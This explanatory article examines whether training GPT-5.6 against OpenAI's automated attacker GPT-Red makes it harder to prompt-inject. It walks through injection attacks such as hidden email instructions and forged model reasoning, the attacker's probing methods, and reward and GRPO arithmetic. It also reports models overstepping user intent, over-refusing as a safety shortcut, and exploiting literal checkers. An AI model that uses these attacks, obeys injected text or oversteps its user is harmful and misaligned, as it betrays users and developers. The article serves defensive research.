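# Does training a flagship language model against an automated attacker make it measurably harder to attack?

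## What attacks on a language model are and what hardening would mean

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI built to attack other language models. OpenAI uses it only in-house and trains the models it sells on the attacks GPT-Red writes. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (15 July 2026), credits this training for the robustness of the GPT-5.6 family's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI calls its "most robust model to prompt injections to date". MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* describes GPT-Red as a sparring partner that helps OpenAI's other models defend themselves against cyberattacks.

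OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 resists attack better than earlier models did, and that training against GPT-Red is the reason. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways. Both claims depend on what "attack" and "robust" mean. The attacker here writes something for the model to read, rather than breaking into a server as in a typical cyberattack.

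### From planted text to unwanted action

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects its output to tools, which are programs that search the web, open files, send email or run code. Software around the model detects tool calls in the output, runs them, and adds the results to the text the model continues from. To do useful work, an agent has to read a lot of material that neither its developer nor its user wrote.

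Suppose Maria asks her email assistant to go through the week's messages and list any meetings. One message is an advertisement from a garden-furniture shop. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, the shop has written an instruction for AI assistants to add a Saturday showroom visit to the reader's calendar. Maria never sees it. The assistant calls its email tool, which returns the plain text of every message, including the hidden instruction. The model's input now contains Maria's request and, several hundred words later, a second request that looks much like it. If the model acts on the second request, it writes a call to the calendar tool, and the surrounding software runs that call as it would any other. Maria gets her list of meetings and, on Saturday, a reminder to visit the showroom.

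The shop sent one email. It had no access to Maria's account, her computer or the assistant. A sender with worse intentions could ask for a copy of her tax return in the same way. The damage depends largely on what the agent can do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which discusses OpenAI's own test results, links the damage to the systems, data and permissions within the agent's reach.

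### Injections and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. The furniture advertisement is an indirect prompt injection, because the text is in outside material that the model reads for someone. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) described this route in *Not what you've signed up for*, when people still usually assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. They showed that it worked against real products, including the GPT-4-powered chat in Microsoft's Bing. A job applicant can also use it by hiding a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate.

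In a direct prompt injection, the user's own message contains the attack. For example, a customer might try to persuade a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules or reveal its confidential instructions. The victim is usually the developer, whereas in an indirect injection it is usually the user.

A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model gives content its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that a jailbreak often doesn't conflict with any earlier instruction in the conversation. It gets around the model's training, whereas a prompt injection gets around somebody's instructions. Some jailbreaks are also prompt injections, because they work by imitating a message from the developer.

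OpenAI's "most robust" claim concerns prompt injection, and the evidence doesn't support extending it to jailbreaks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the attacker, acknowledges that the attacker has had less training on jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, shows Sol performing about the same as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's jailbreak test.

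### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI would determine what Maria's assistant should have done by ranking the sources of its instructions, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed it in 2024 by analogy with operating systems, which give some programs full privileges and restrict others. They argued that language models at the time ran every instruction with full privileges, whoever had written it.

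OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the current order of instruction sources, from highest to lowest authority, as system, developer, user and tool. System messages can carry safety policies, and developer messages carry guidance from whoever built the product. User messages come from the person using it, and tool outputs are material retrieved from a search, a file or an inbox. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher source. In OpenAI's example, the developer tells a mathematics tutor to help without giving away answers, and a student asks for just the answer. The model should start factoring the equation with the student instead.

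The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If a customer asks a developer's car-sales bot to speak Spanish, the request doesn't conflict with the developer's instructions, so the bot should switch to Spanish. If the customer tells the bot that it is now a gardening helper, the bot should keep selling cars. Wallace and colleagues called the first kind of instruction aligned and the second misaligned, and wanted models to ignore misaligned instructions where possible and otherwise refuse.

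Tool outputs are the awkward case. For its 2024 training data, the team assumed that any instruction in a web page or tool result was misaligned. That assumption works in the furniture shop example, but it works less well when Maria forwards a form from her landlord and asks the assistant to fill it in as the form directs, because she wants the assistant to follow instructions that someone else wrote. A model that never acted on anything in lower-ranked text would be safe from injection, but the team noted that it would also be much worse at following instructions.

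### Why models mix up instructions and data

A system can only use a ranking of sources if it can tell the sources apart. When a website passes a visitor's input to a database, the programmer can send the command and the input separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent fix. The model receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training it to favour instructions over data adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not have, and he concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. His argument concerns whether attacks can be ruled out entirely, and it leaves open how rare successful ones could become.

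Developers put special markers around each message to show whether it came from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these markers determine which role a model assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of every role and trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. Then they placed a whole conversation, including the model's own reasoning, inside the markers for a user's message. The style of the reasoning outweighed the markers. The classifier still identified it as reasoning, with an average probability of 85 percent, and gave the label "user" 2 percent.

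Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. In a separate experiment, the team disguised attack text as the model's own reasoning, then reworded it to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent. The rewording result is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the style themselves and measured the effect. None of these experiments included GPT-5.6, so they describe the problem OpenAI's training had to solve but cannot show whether the training solved it.

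Ye and colleagues also draw a distinction that much of the question depends on. A model can resist the line hidden in the furniture shop's advertisement through role perception, which means it recognises the advertisement as outside material, so the line's wording makes no difference. Or it can resist through attack memorisation, which means the line resembles attacks it saw in training. The two produce the same score on familiar attacks but different scores on new ones.

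### What the claim does not cover

The word "cyberattack" usually covers much that this kind of training does not affect, such as attacks on the servers and code around the model. David C recommends that designers rely mainly on safeguards in ordinary software, with plain rules that limit what the system can do whatever the model outputs. If Maria's assistant had no permission to write to her calendar, the shop's attack would fail, but the model would be just as easy to manipulate. Such safeguards may well protect users better than any training, but they are not evidence that the model itself is harder to attack.

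Another is the model's willingness to help hackers. A user who asks for working malware is misusing the model directly, not injecting instructions into someone else's agent. OpenAI reports in the system card that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. That figure covers misuse by users, and the safeguards include filters outside the model.

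An agent may also hack unprompted, with no attacker involved. According to the same system card, GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though the absolute rates are low. This is consistent with the claim about GPT-Red, since a model can become harder for attackers to hijack and still become more likely to overstep on its own.

### Counting successful attacks

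The basic measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. It can be calculated per attempt or per scenario, and the results can differ widely. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of ten test scenarios, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The ASR per attempt is 1 percent. The ASR per scenario is 100 percent if each scenario had one success, but 10 percent if all ten successes were in the same scenario. OpenAI uses both measures, so its figures are not always directly comparable. In the GPT-Red paper, Wallace and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, while the system card's figures for GPT-Red's attacks divide successful attempts by all attempts.

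An ASR also depends on which attacks are used against the target. In one test by Ye and colleagues, an agent had to summarise a web page while it had access to a file of secrets. Standard injections succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against every model but one. When the researchers added forged reasoning to the same malicious command, with the models and task unchanged, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent on every model. A low ASR in a laboratory is therefore not the probability that a real attacker will get into a real product, as TechRepublic warned.

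A model can also achieve a low ASR by being less useful. A model that answers every message with an apology has an ASR of zero, as does an assistant that declines to open email from strangers. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that a model can appear safer by refusing more or becoming less capable, and in its March 2026 work on the instruction hierarchy it describes excessive refusal as the classic shortcut that models learn when rewarded for safety.

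Hardening may also make a model worse in ways that a count of refusals would miss. In that March work, OpenAI trained a small model, GPT-5 Mini, to respect the hierarchy and compared it with the original. One test of needless refusal improved from 0.79 to 1.00, another slipped from 0.91 to 0.90, and scores on hard science questions stayed at 0.83. But the share of chat comparisons that the model won against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a separate preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists these numbers under the heading "No capability regressions". The drops are small and may be noise.

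Two further measures help detect the shortcut. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the model completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks it still completes when an attack is present. For Maria, success means a correct list of meetings and an untouched calendar. If the assistant spots the hidden line and abandons the whole inbox, it stops the shop's attack, but anyone who emails her could stop it from working by including a similar line.

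### What a positive answer requires

To show that training against an automated attacker hardens a model, a developer has to show that fewer attacks succeed against the trained model than against the earlier one when the attacks are equally strong and numerous. The developer also has to show that the same trained model better resists attackers that had no part in the training and remains about as useful as before.

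The requirement about outside attackers is the hardest to meet. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its resistance to more of them could come from memorising those attacks as easily as from recognising attacks in general. Better evidence comes from attacks by people, by programs built on other principles, and by a new attacker trained against the finished model. A weaker test is to leave one kind of attack out of the training data and try it on the model afterwards. Wallace and colleagues did this with jailbreaks in 2024 and found that robustness rose by more than 30 percent, which suggests that such training can help against attacks it didn't include.

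How useful an assistant must remain depends on the product. A bank might accept one that refuses one legitimate request in fifty if it never carried out payment instructions from strangers' emails, but the same trade would make no sense for an assistant that sorts recipes.

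## How a target model is trained against an attacker model

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks and rewarding it for resisting them. When another language model writes the attacks, it is called the attacker model, and the model learning to resist them is called the target model, or the "defender" in many papers. OpenAI trains both by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the first model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

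### One round of GPT-Red's training

Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's training as a cycle of seven steps. With Maria's email assistant as the scenario, one round would go like this:

1. The training software picks a task and a target. The task is Maria's request for a list of the week's meetings, and the target is one of OpenAI's models, running as her assistant.
2. The software picks the place that the attacker may edit, usually the result of a tool call, and a goal that suits the scenario. The place might be the body of the furniture shop's email, and the goal might be to have Maria's tax return sent to an outside address. The attacker receives the goal and some background, such as Maria's request.
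3. The attacker drafts some text, tries it on the target, examines the result and revises. Eventually it submits a final version. The software discards the practice runs.
4. The software checks that the attack obeys the scenario's rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. If the attack is valid, the software inserts it into the email and resumes the target's run from that point.
6. The software scores the two models separately. The attacker's score depends on whether the tax return went out, and the target's depends on whether it resisted the attack and gave Maria her list.
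7. The software updates both models, each on its own attempts and scores.

The attacks change during training. Early on, GPT-Red mostly wrote blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later it forged passages that looked like the target's own reasoning, exploiting a weakness that Ye and colleagues found independently. In smaller trial runs, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip whenever the target learned to resist the current type of attack, after which the attacker switched to another.

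### The attacker's tools and limits

GPT-Red uses a terminal to write a draft attack to a file, then gives the file's location to a query tool, which inserts the draft into the scenario and runs the target. The tool can return the target's trajectory (the full record of what it did), feedback from language models acting as judges, and token likelihoods (the probabilities the target assigned to each word or word fragment). The likelihoods can show that a draft made the harmful action more probable even if it didn't trigger it.

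The terminal lets GPT-Red automate its search. In one run that Wallace and colleagues reproduce, the target had to pick out the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a script that tested five wordings of the same trick, five times each. Four wordings produced the wrong brand every time, and the other did so once. GPT-Red submitted one of the reliable four. In another run, it worked out a secret PIN by splitting the possible numbers into groups and narrowing them down. Revising attacks in response to results appears to help, since an untrained attacker with a fixed number of queries broke more scenarios by refining its attacks in sequence than by making independent attempts.

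The limits on editing are meant to match what a real outsider could do. GPT-Red can change a single tool result or a small set of unprivileged files. It could replace one web search result or a downloaded market report, but it can't edit the file where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. Some scenarios also cap the attack's length or require it to fit the format of the surrounding data. Programs and language-model judges reject anything that breaks these rules. Without the rules, an attacker could succeed easily by rewriting the search tool itself, and the target would be training against attacks that no real outsider could carry out.

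In other ways, GPT-Red's task is easier than the furniture shop's. Wallace and colleagues call its access "black-box" because it can only query the target, but it often gets likelihoods and sometimes the whole trajectory. The shop would probably get no feedback unless a visitor came on Saturday. However, a real attacker can plant text in more than one place. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that can inject text at several points in one task and reword each later injection according to how the target handled the earlier ones. GPT-Red's rules for indirect injection give the target less practice against such attacks.

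### Turning ordinary tasks into attack scenarios

A long training run needs far more scenarios than people could write by hand, so OpenAI converted tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary skills. Software interrupts each task at a tool call, marks part of the result as editable and adds a harmful goal. The converted tasks cover web browsing, email and calendars, coding, and the kinds of functions that outside developers connect to OpenAI's models. One advantage is that the target encounters attacks in the same kinds of work it is learning to do.

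For some attacks, GPT-Red must submit only an image, which it makes with an image generator. The image might be a banner on a web page that the target views through screenshots, as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser agent does. If the image replaces a document that the target needs, it must keep the facts that answer the user's question. Otherwise the target would fail its task even if it ignored the attack.

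The direct injection scenarios build on *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI paper behind the March experiment with GPT-5 Mini. A higher-ranked message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN or always answering in a fixed format. The attacker writes a lower-ranked message to make the target break it, and a short program checks the target's answer. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect a wrong choice between instructions rather than a hard problem.

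A checking program is harder to fool than a language-model judge, but it applies rules literally. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, the rule banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program would count as a violation. The team reports that its attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. These successes are due more to the scoring than to weaknesses in the target, so a target trained on them learns little about hijacking.

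Jailbreak scenarios have no simple test of success, so a judge scores how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. To stop the attacker from cheating, Wallace and colleagues filter out attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation or similar reworking, as well as messages that no plausible user would write.

### Why GPT-Red faced many targets

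OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a range of its own models, up to and including GPT-5.5. In preliminary runs with a single target, attackers often settled on a narrow set of tricks, a problem called mode collapse. When several targets have different weaknesses, one trick is less likely to work on all of them, so the attacker benefits from probing each target before choosing an attack. Wallace and colleagues checked this by training an early attacker against nine targets with fixed weights. When they replayed the attacks that had worked on one target against the other eight, many failed.

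How much the targets were learning during the main run is less clear. Wallace and colleagues say in one place that GPT-Red and its targets trained simultaneously, and in another that GPT-Red trained on "a suite of past defender models". If most of those models were frozen, GPT-Red was mostly practicing against fixed targets rather than targets that kept improving alongside it.

### Two stages that are easy to confuse

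OpenAI first trained GPT-Red and then used it to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. It learned by self-play, in which the attacker and target train against each other at the same time. OpenAI mixed in some of its usual training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay honest and good at coding and following instructions. The run took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 production model.

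According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red wrote its attacks for GPT-5.6 after GPT-Red's own training had finished. OpenAI then included those attacks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, alongside a wide range of ordinary and safety tasks. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that GPT-Red learned from GPT-5.6 in return. MIT Technology Review's sparring-partner comparison therefore fits the models GPT-Red attacked during its own training better than it fits GPT-5.6.

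OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-Red could query the partly trained GPT-5.6 while writing its attacks. Attacks written in advance become easier to resist as the target improves, whereas an attacker that can query the target can search for its remaining weaknesses, even if the attacker's own weights are fixed. Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a target, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing, which suggests that the attacks were written in advance. If so, any further escalation would happen between releases, when OpenAI trains the next attacker against GPT-5.6.

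OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement, or since GPT-5.2, according to the paper. Either way, GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from a weaker version of GPT-Red, so comparing it with GPT-5.6 can't isolate the effect of training against an automated attacker.

### What the rewards favour

Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's rewards in words and give no formulas. Two academic teams that train models against indirect injection do give them. Let A be 1 if the target carries out the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be 1 if the target completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, start from the simplest version:

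- attacker's reward = A
- target's reward = T × (1 − A)

The target earns 1 for finishing the user's task without being hijacked and 0 for everything else. Zhang and colleagues use a more graded scheme. Their attacker earns A + 0.05 × (1 − A) × F, where F is 1 if its text has the required format, so a failed attack earns slightly more if it is correctly formatted. Their target earns 1 for finishing the task without being hijacked, −0.2 for failing the task without being hijacked, and −1 for being hijacked, whether or not it finished the task.

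In Maria's case, the target's rewards would be:

| What the assistant does | A | T | Simple reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the meetings and ignores the hidden text | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Notices something odd and abandons the inbox | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Lists the meetings and sends the tax return | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sends the tax return and produces no list | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

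Under both schemes, an assistant that leaks the tax return gets no credit for also producing a good list. Only the graded scheme can make giving up worthwhile. Suppose an assistant that carries on with the inbox is hijacked with probability p and otherwise finishes the job safely. Under the simple scheme, carrying on scores 1 − p on average and giving up scores 0, so giving up is never better. Under the graded scheme, carrying on scores 1 − 2p on average and giving up scores −0.2, so giving up is better once p exceeds 60 percent. If a hijack scored −10 instead of −1, the threshold would fall to about 11 percent, and the assistant would drop tasks much more readily. The developer therefore partly sets the balance between security and usefulness by choosing these scores before training starts.

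An obvious way to reward the attacker is to give it the opposite of the target's reward, which makes the contest zero-sum. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this for jailbreaks. The attacker also disguises harmless requests as harmful ones and wins if the target refuses them, which is meant to keep the target from refusing everything.

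In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that giving the attacker the inverse of the target's reward makes its job too easy, because it can win by getting the target to produce gibberish, without finding a safety problem. They instead reward the attacker for making the target treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's rewards are typically asymmetric, with separate checks for the attacker's goal and the user's task, though in the rule-breaking scenarios one side's win is often the other's loss.

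### From scores to a changed model

A reward is only a number, and the training software still has to turn it into a change in the model's weights. OpenAI doesn't name the method it used for GPT-Red. A common one is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *OR Else* (2026) traces to an earlier paper called *DeepSeekMath*. He and colleagues use it to train their attacker. Older methods train an additional model, called a critic, to predict how well an attempt should score. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, GRPO does without the critic and compares each attempt with others at the same task:

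advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose an attacker writes eight attacks for Maria's inbox and two of them succeed. Those two earn 1 each, and the other six earn 0, whether they failed or broke the rules.

- The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ, is √(2 × 6) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.433.
- Each successful attack has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73.
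- Each of the others has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The software then changes the weights in proportion to these advantages, so that every word of the two successful attacks becomes more likely in that context and every word of the other six becomes less likely. The method doesn't identify which words made an attack succeed, so it reinforces a polite greeting in a successful attack as much as the trick that followed it. The trick stands out only over many groups. In the version DeepSeek describes, the method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference copy.

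If all eight attacks fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed, because every reward equals the mean of 1. The standard deviation is also 0 in both cases, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with rewards of 0 or 1, the group's standard deviation sets the size of the whole update. The update is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail.

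A group of attempts gives no training signal if they all succeed or all fail. If each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, the chance is less than 1 percent when half the attacks succeed, 66 percent when 5 percent succeed, and 92 percent when 1 percent succeed.

The same arithmetic applies to the target. Suppose it makes eight attempts at Maria's request with the same hidden text in the inbox. Five times it produces the list safely, twice it gives up, and once it sends the tax return. Under the simple scheme, the five successful runs each get an advantage of about +0.77 and the other three each get −1.29, so the update discourages giving up as strongly as leaking the tax return. With the graded rewards, the advantages would be about +0.74 for success, −0.87 for giving up and −1.94 for the leak.

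If the target resists all eight times and finishes the task, it gets no update from that attack. An attacker is therefore useful for training only while it sometimes wins, which is a practical reason to let it improve along with the target. When the updates stop, the developer knows only that the target can resist this particular attacker.

Developers have several ways to preserve the training signal. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, discards groups in which every attempt gets the same result and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Zhang and colleagues first train their attacker to imitate successful attacks by stronger models, because an attacker that starts from scratch succeeds too rarely to learn. GPT-Red's practice queries probably help in a similar way, by making it more likely that at least some final attacks work. Graded scores also help, because a judge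 can give eight failed jailbreaks eight different scores, and the attacker can learn which ones came closest to working.

### Four ways to supply the attacks

The option that requires the fewest resources is a fixed set of attacks, which a developer can collect from human testers, templates or attempts on live products. Models are easy to compare because they can all face the same set, but the attacks don't change as the target learns. Wallace and colleagues argue that these sets are so small that models can overfit to their patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers that adapt.

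A developer can instead prompt an existing model to write attacks during the target's training. Guo and colleagues did this to train GPT-5 Mini, using an attacker model without safety guardrails. They explained the instruction hierarchy to the attacker, told it to explore several strategies, and gave it a limited number of calls to a tool that tested each draft on the current version of the target. The attacker's weights never changed, but its attacks got harder over time because it kept revising them against an improving target. It could not carry a discovery from one scenario to the next, since it started each one with the same weights and instructions.

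In the workflow that He and colleagues describe, a developer trains an attacker against the original target and saves every attack that succeeds during training. The developer then trains the target on those attacks. Because the attacker doesn't train against the hardened target, it can't discover attacks that still work on it. Many teams therefore repeat the process, training a new attacker against the improved target each time. Paulus and colleagues consider this inefficient and potentially unstable, and prefer to train both models at once.

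Live self-play trains the attacker and the target at the same time, but teams disagree about whether they should be the same model. Liu and colleagues use a single model that writes an attack in one turn and answers it in the next, which saves computing. Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a target. They also worry that the two goals interfere with each other when one set of weights is trained for both. GPT-Red and its targets are separate models.

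Another weakness of self-play is that each side may adapt only to its current opponent. A target trained for a week to resist forged reasoning could lose its resistance to simpler tricks that the attacker no longer uses. Zhang and colleagues keep frozen copies of earlier attackers and targets and mix them in with the current ones, so the target still faces old attacks and the attacker faces targets that behave in different ways.

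GPT-5.6's training combines these approaches. Its attacker learned through self-play but, as far as OpenAI has described the process, stopped learning before it supplied attacks to GPT-5.6. Experiments on smaller models that compare trained and fixed attackers are therefore relevant to GPT-5.6, but results for full self-play may not apply to it.

### Three ways to train the target

The simplest way to use the attacks is supervised fine-tuning, in which the target learns to imitate a correct example. In the version that He and colleagues tested, the developer records the target completing Maria's request with a clean inbox, then adds the hidden text to the inbox and trains the target to take exactly the same actions. The target gets a complete example to copy, but no practice in recovering if it departs from that example. Zhang and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning as a finishing step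 after self-play. Their attackers attack two stronger models, and the target learns from 5,760 runs that completed the user's task safely, most of them under attack.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same attack, and each update makes the target more likely to give the better response relative to the worse one. Paulus and colleagues chose this method because language-model judges compare two answers more reliably than they score a single one. How well a chatbot deflected a harmful request is a matter of degree, and a judge may score the same answer differently on different occasions. The method makes less difference when a program can check the result, such as whether an email left Maria's account.

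In reinforcement learning, the target attempts the task in its own way while under attack and gets a score, so it learns from its own mistakes. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 this way, and Guo and colleagues did the same with GPT-5 Mini. The developer needs only the attack and a way to score the outcome, with no example answers or pairs of answers. The method therefore suits an attacker that produces far more attacks than anyone could write model answers for.

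A long task usually ends in a single score, which makes it hard to tell which step went wrong. Under the simple reward, an assistant that ignores the hidden text but gets a meeting date wrong receives the same zero as one that sends off the tax return. A target can respond by giving up whenever outside material looks suspicious, He and colleagues warn. They added a second training signal that gives credit or blame to individual words. Guo and colleagues added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing it counts as failure. When they left those tasks out, the model refused significantly more often.

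## What theory and earlier experience with images and Go predict

Researchers were training models against automated attackers years before GPT-Red. They began with image classifiers, programs that label pictures, after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture it had got right. While trying to fix this, they defined precisely what adversarial training is supposed to achieve.

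### Training against the worst allowed attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single formula:

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ stands for the model's weights. The loss L is high when the model gets the label wrong. The attacker may add any change δ from an allowed set S, such as every change that shifts each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. In this min-max problem, the inner part of the formula finds the most damaging change, and the outer part chooses weights that keep the resulting loss low on average. For Maria's assistant, x would be her request and her inbox, and δ would be the text that the furniture shop may plant. The loss would be high if her tax return went out or her list never arrived.

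If a developer solved the inner problem exactly and the highest loss was close to zero, that would guarantee that no attack in S works, though attacks outside S still might. Since nobody can try every possible change to a picture, Mądry and colleagues used a search called projected gradient descent. It starts from a random change, then repeatedly calculates which way to shift each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step, and moves back into S if the step left it. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five pictures. For each picture, the runs ended at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based methods probably wouldn't find changes with a much higher loss, but they couldn't rule out a few isolated exceptions.

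A learned attacker such as GPT-Red replaces this search with one whose limits are much harder to know. Its best attack can't succeed more often than the strongest attack allowed, so its success rate is only a lower bound on the target's true weakness. Suppose the shop could plant three texts, which would hijack Maria's assistant 10, 5 and 60 percent of the time, and the attacker model never finds the third. The developer measures a worst case of 10 percent, trains the assistant until the first two texts each work 1 percent of the time, and records a tenfold improvement. The true worst case may still be 60 percent. It may also have fallen, if the assistant learned something general from the first two texts, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

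### Best responses and going in circles

In game theory, a best response is the strategy that does best against a particular opponent. A target's exploitability is how much more a best response gains against it than an attacker would gain if both sides played perfectly. In a large game nobody can calculate a best response, so researchers freeze the finished target and train the strongest new attacker they can. This again gives a lower bound on the target's exploitability.

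In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, perfect play by both sides averages 0. A player who picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. If she plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so her exploitability is 0.25. If she always plays rock, that opponent wins every round, so her exploitability is 1.

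Suppose two programs learn rock-paper-scissors by playing each other. The first always plays rock, so the second learns to always play paper. The first then switches to scissors, the second to rock, the first to paper, and the second to scissors, which leads the first back to rock. Both programs have an exploitability of 1 throughout, even though each update looks like progress because the new strategy beats the opponent's latest one every time.

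Training against a population helps because the program keeps facing old opponents. A program that always plays scissors scores 1 against an opponent that has just settled on paper, but averages 0 against an equal mix of all three moves, so it gains nothing by specialising. If the trainer also keeps adding the opponent that best exploits the program's current habits, the program starts to lose points for favouring any one move. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) applied this idea to language models, using a population of attackers. The aim was an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

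Liu and colleagues prove that a target at such an equilibrium would answer every prompt safely. Suppose one prompt still drew an unsafe answer, which gives the target the lowest possible score of −1. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the target's score at equilibrium must already be −1. But the target could then raise its score to at least 0 by answering safely, so this would not be an equilibrium. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium, and "safely" means only that the scoring model classifies the answer as safe.

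### What happened with image classifiers

Adversarial training worked on images, within the limits the researchers had set. Mądry and colleagues' best network correctly labelled more than 89 percent of handwritten digits against the strongest attacks in their tests. Accuracy was 46 percent on small colour photographs, a harder task. Against weaker attacks, made without access to the network, accuracy was more than 95 percent on digits and 64 percent on photographs.

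*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) is closer to what OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, because many of the attacks in training came from other models with fixed weights. The test used attacks built on three models not used in training. Resistance to all of these attacks improved significantly, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell slightly.

That improvement did not hold up against better attacks. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), noted that a fairly simple attack could still get around the defence. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) then built attacks on four classifiers and tried them on those four and on three others hardened by ensemble training. The average success rate was over 98.6 percent, so the average for the three hardened classifiers was at least 96.7 percent, even if every attack on the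 other four succeeded. The 2017 test had used attackers from outside the training, as a good test should, but only ones available at the time.

Image researchers also found a kind of overfitting unrelated to the attacker's style. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) showed that, after a certain point, further adversarial training kept improving results on attacked training pictures but worsened them on attacked new ones. In one case, using an earlier version of the network cut the error rate under attack from 31.1 to 28.4 percent. More data largely removed the problem. When *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 20 million computer-generated pictures, the network performed best at the end of training. This supports OpenAI's practice of converting large numbers of ordinary tasks into attack scenarios, but more scenarios from the same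 attacker don't necessarily add more kinds of attack.

### Go programs against new attackers

Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go. The best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a program doesn't have to give up ordinary skill to become harder to beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query the copy's network but not see its weights.

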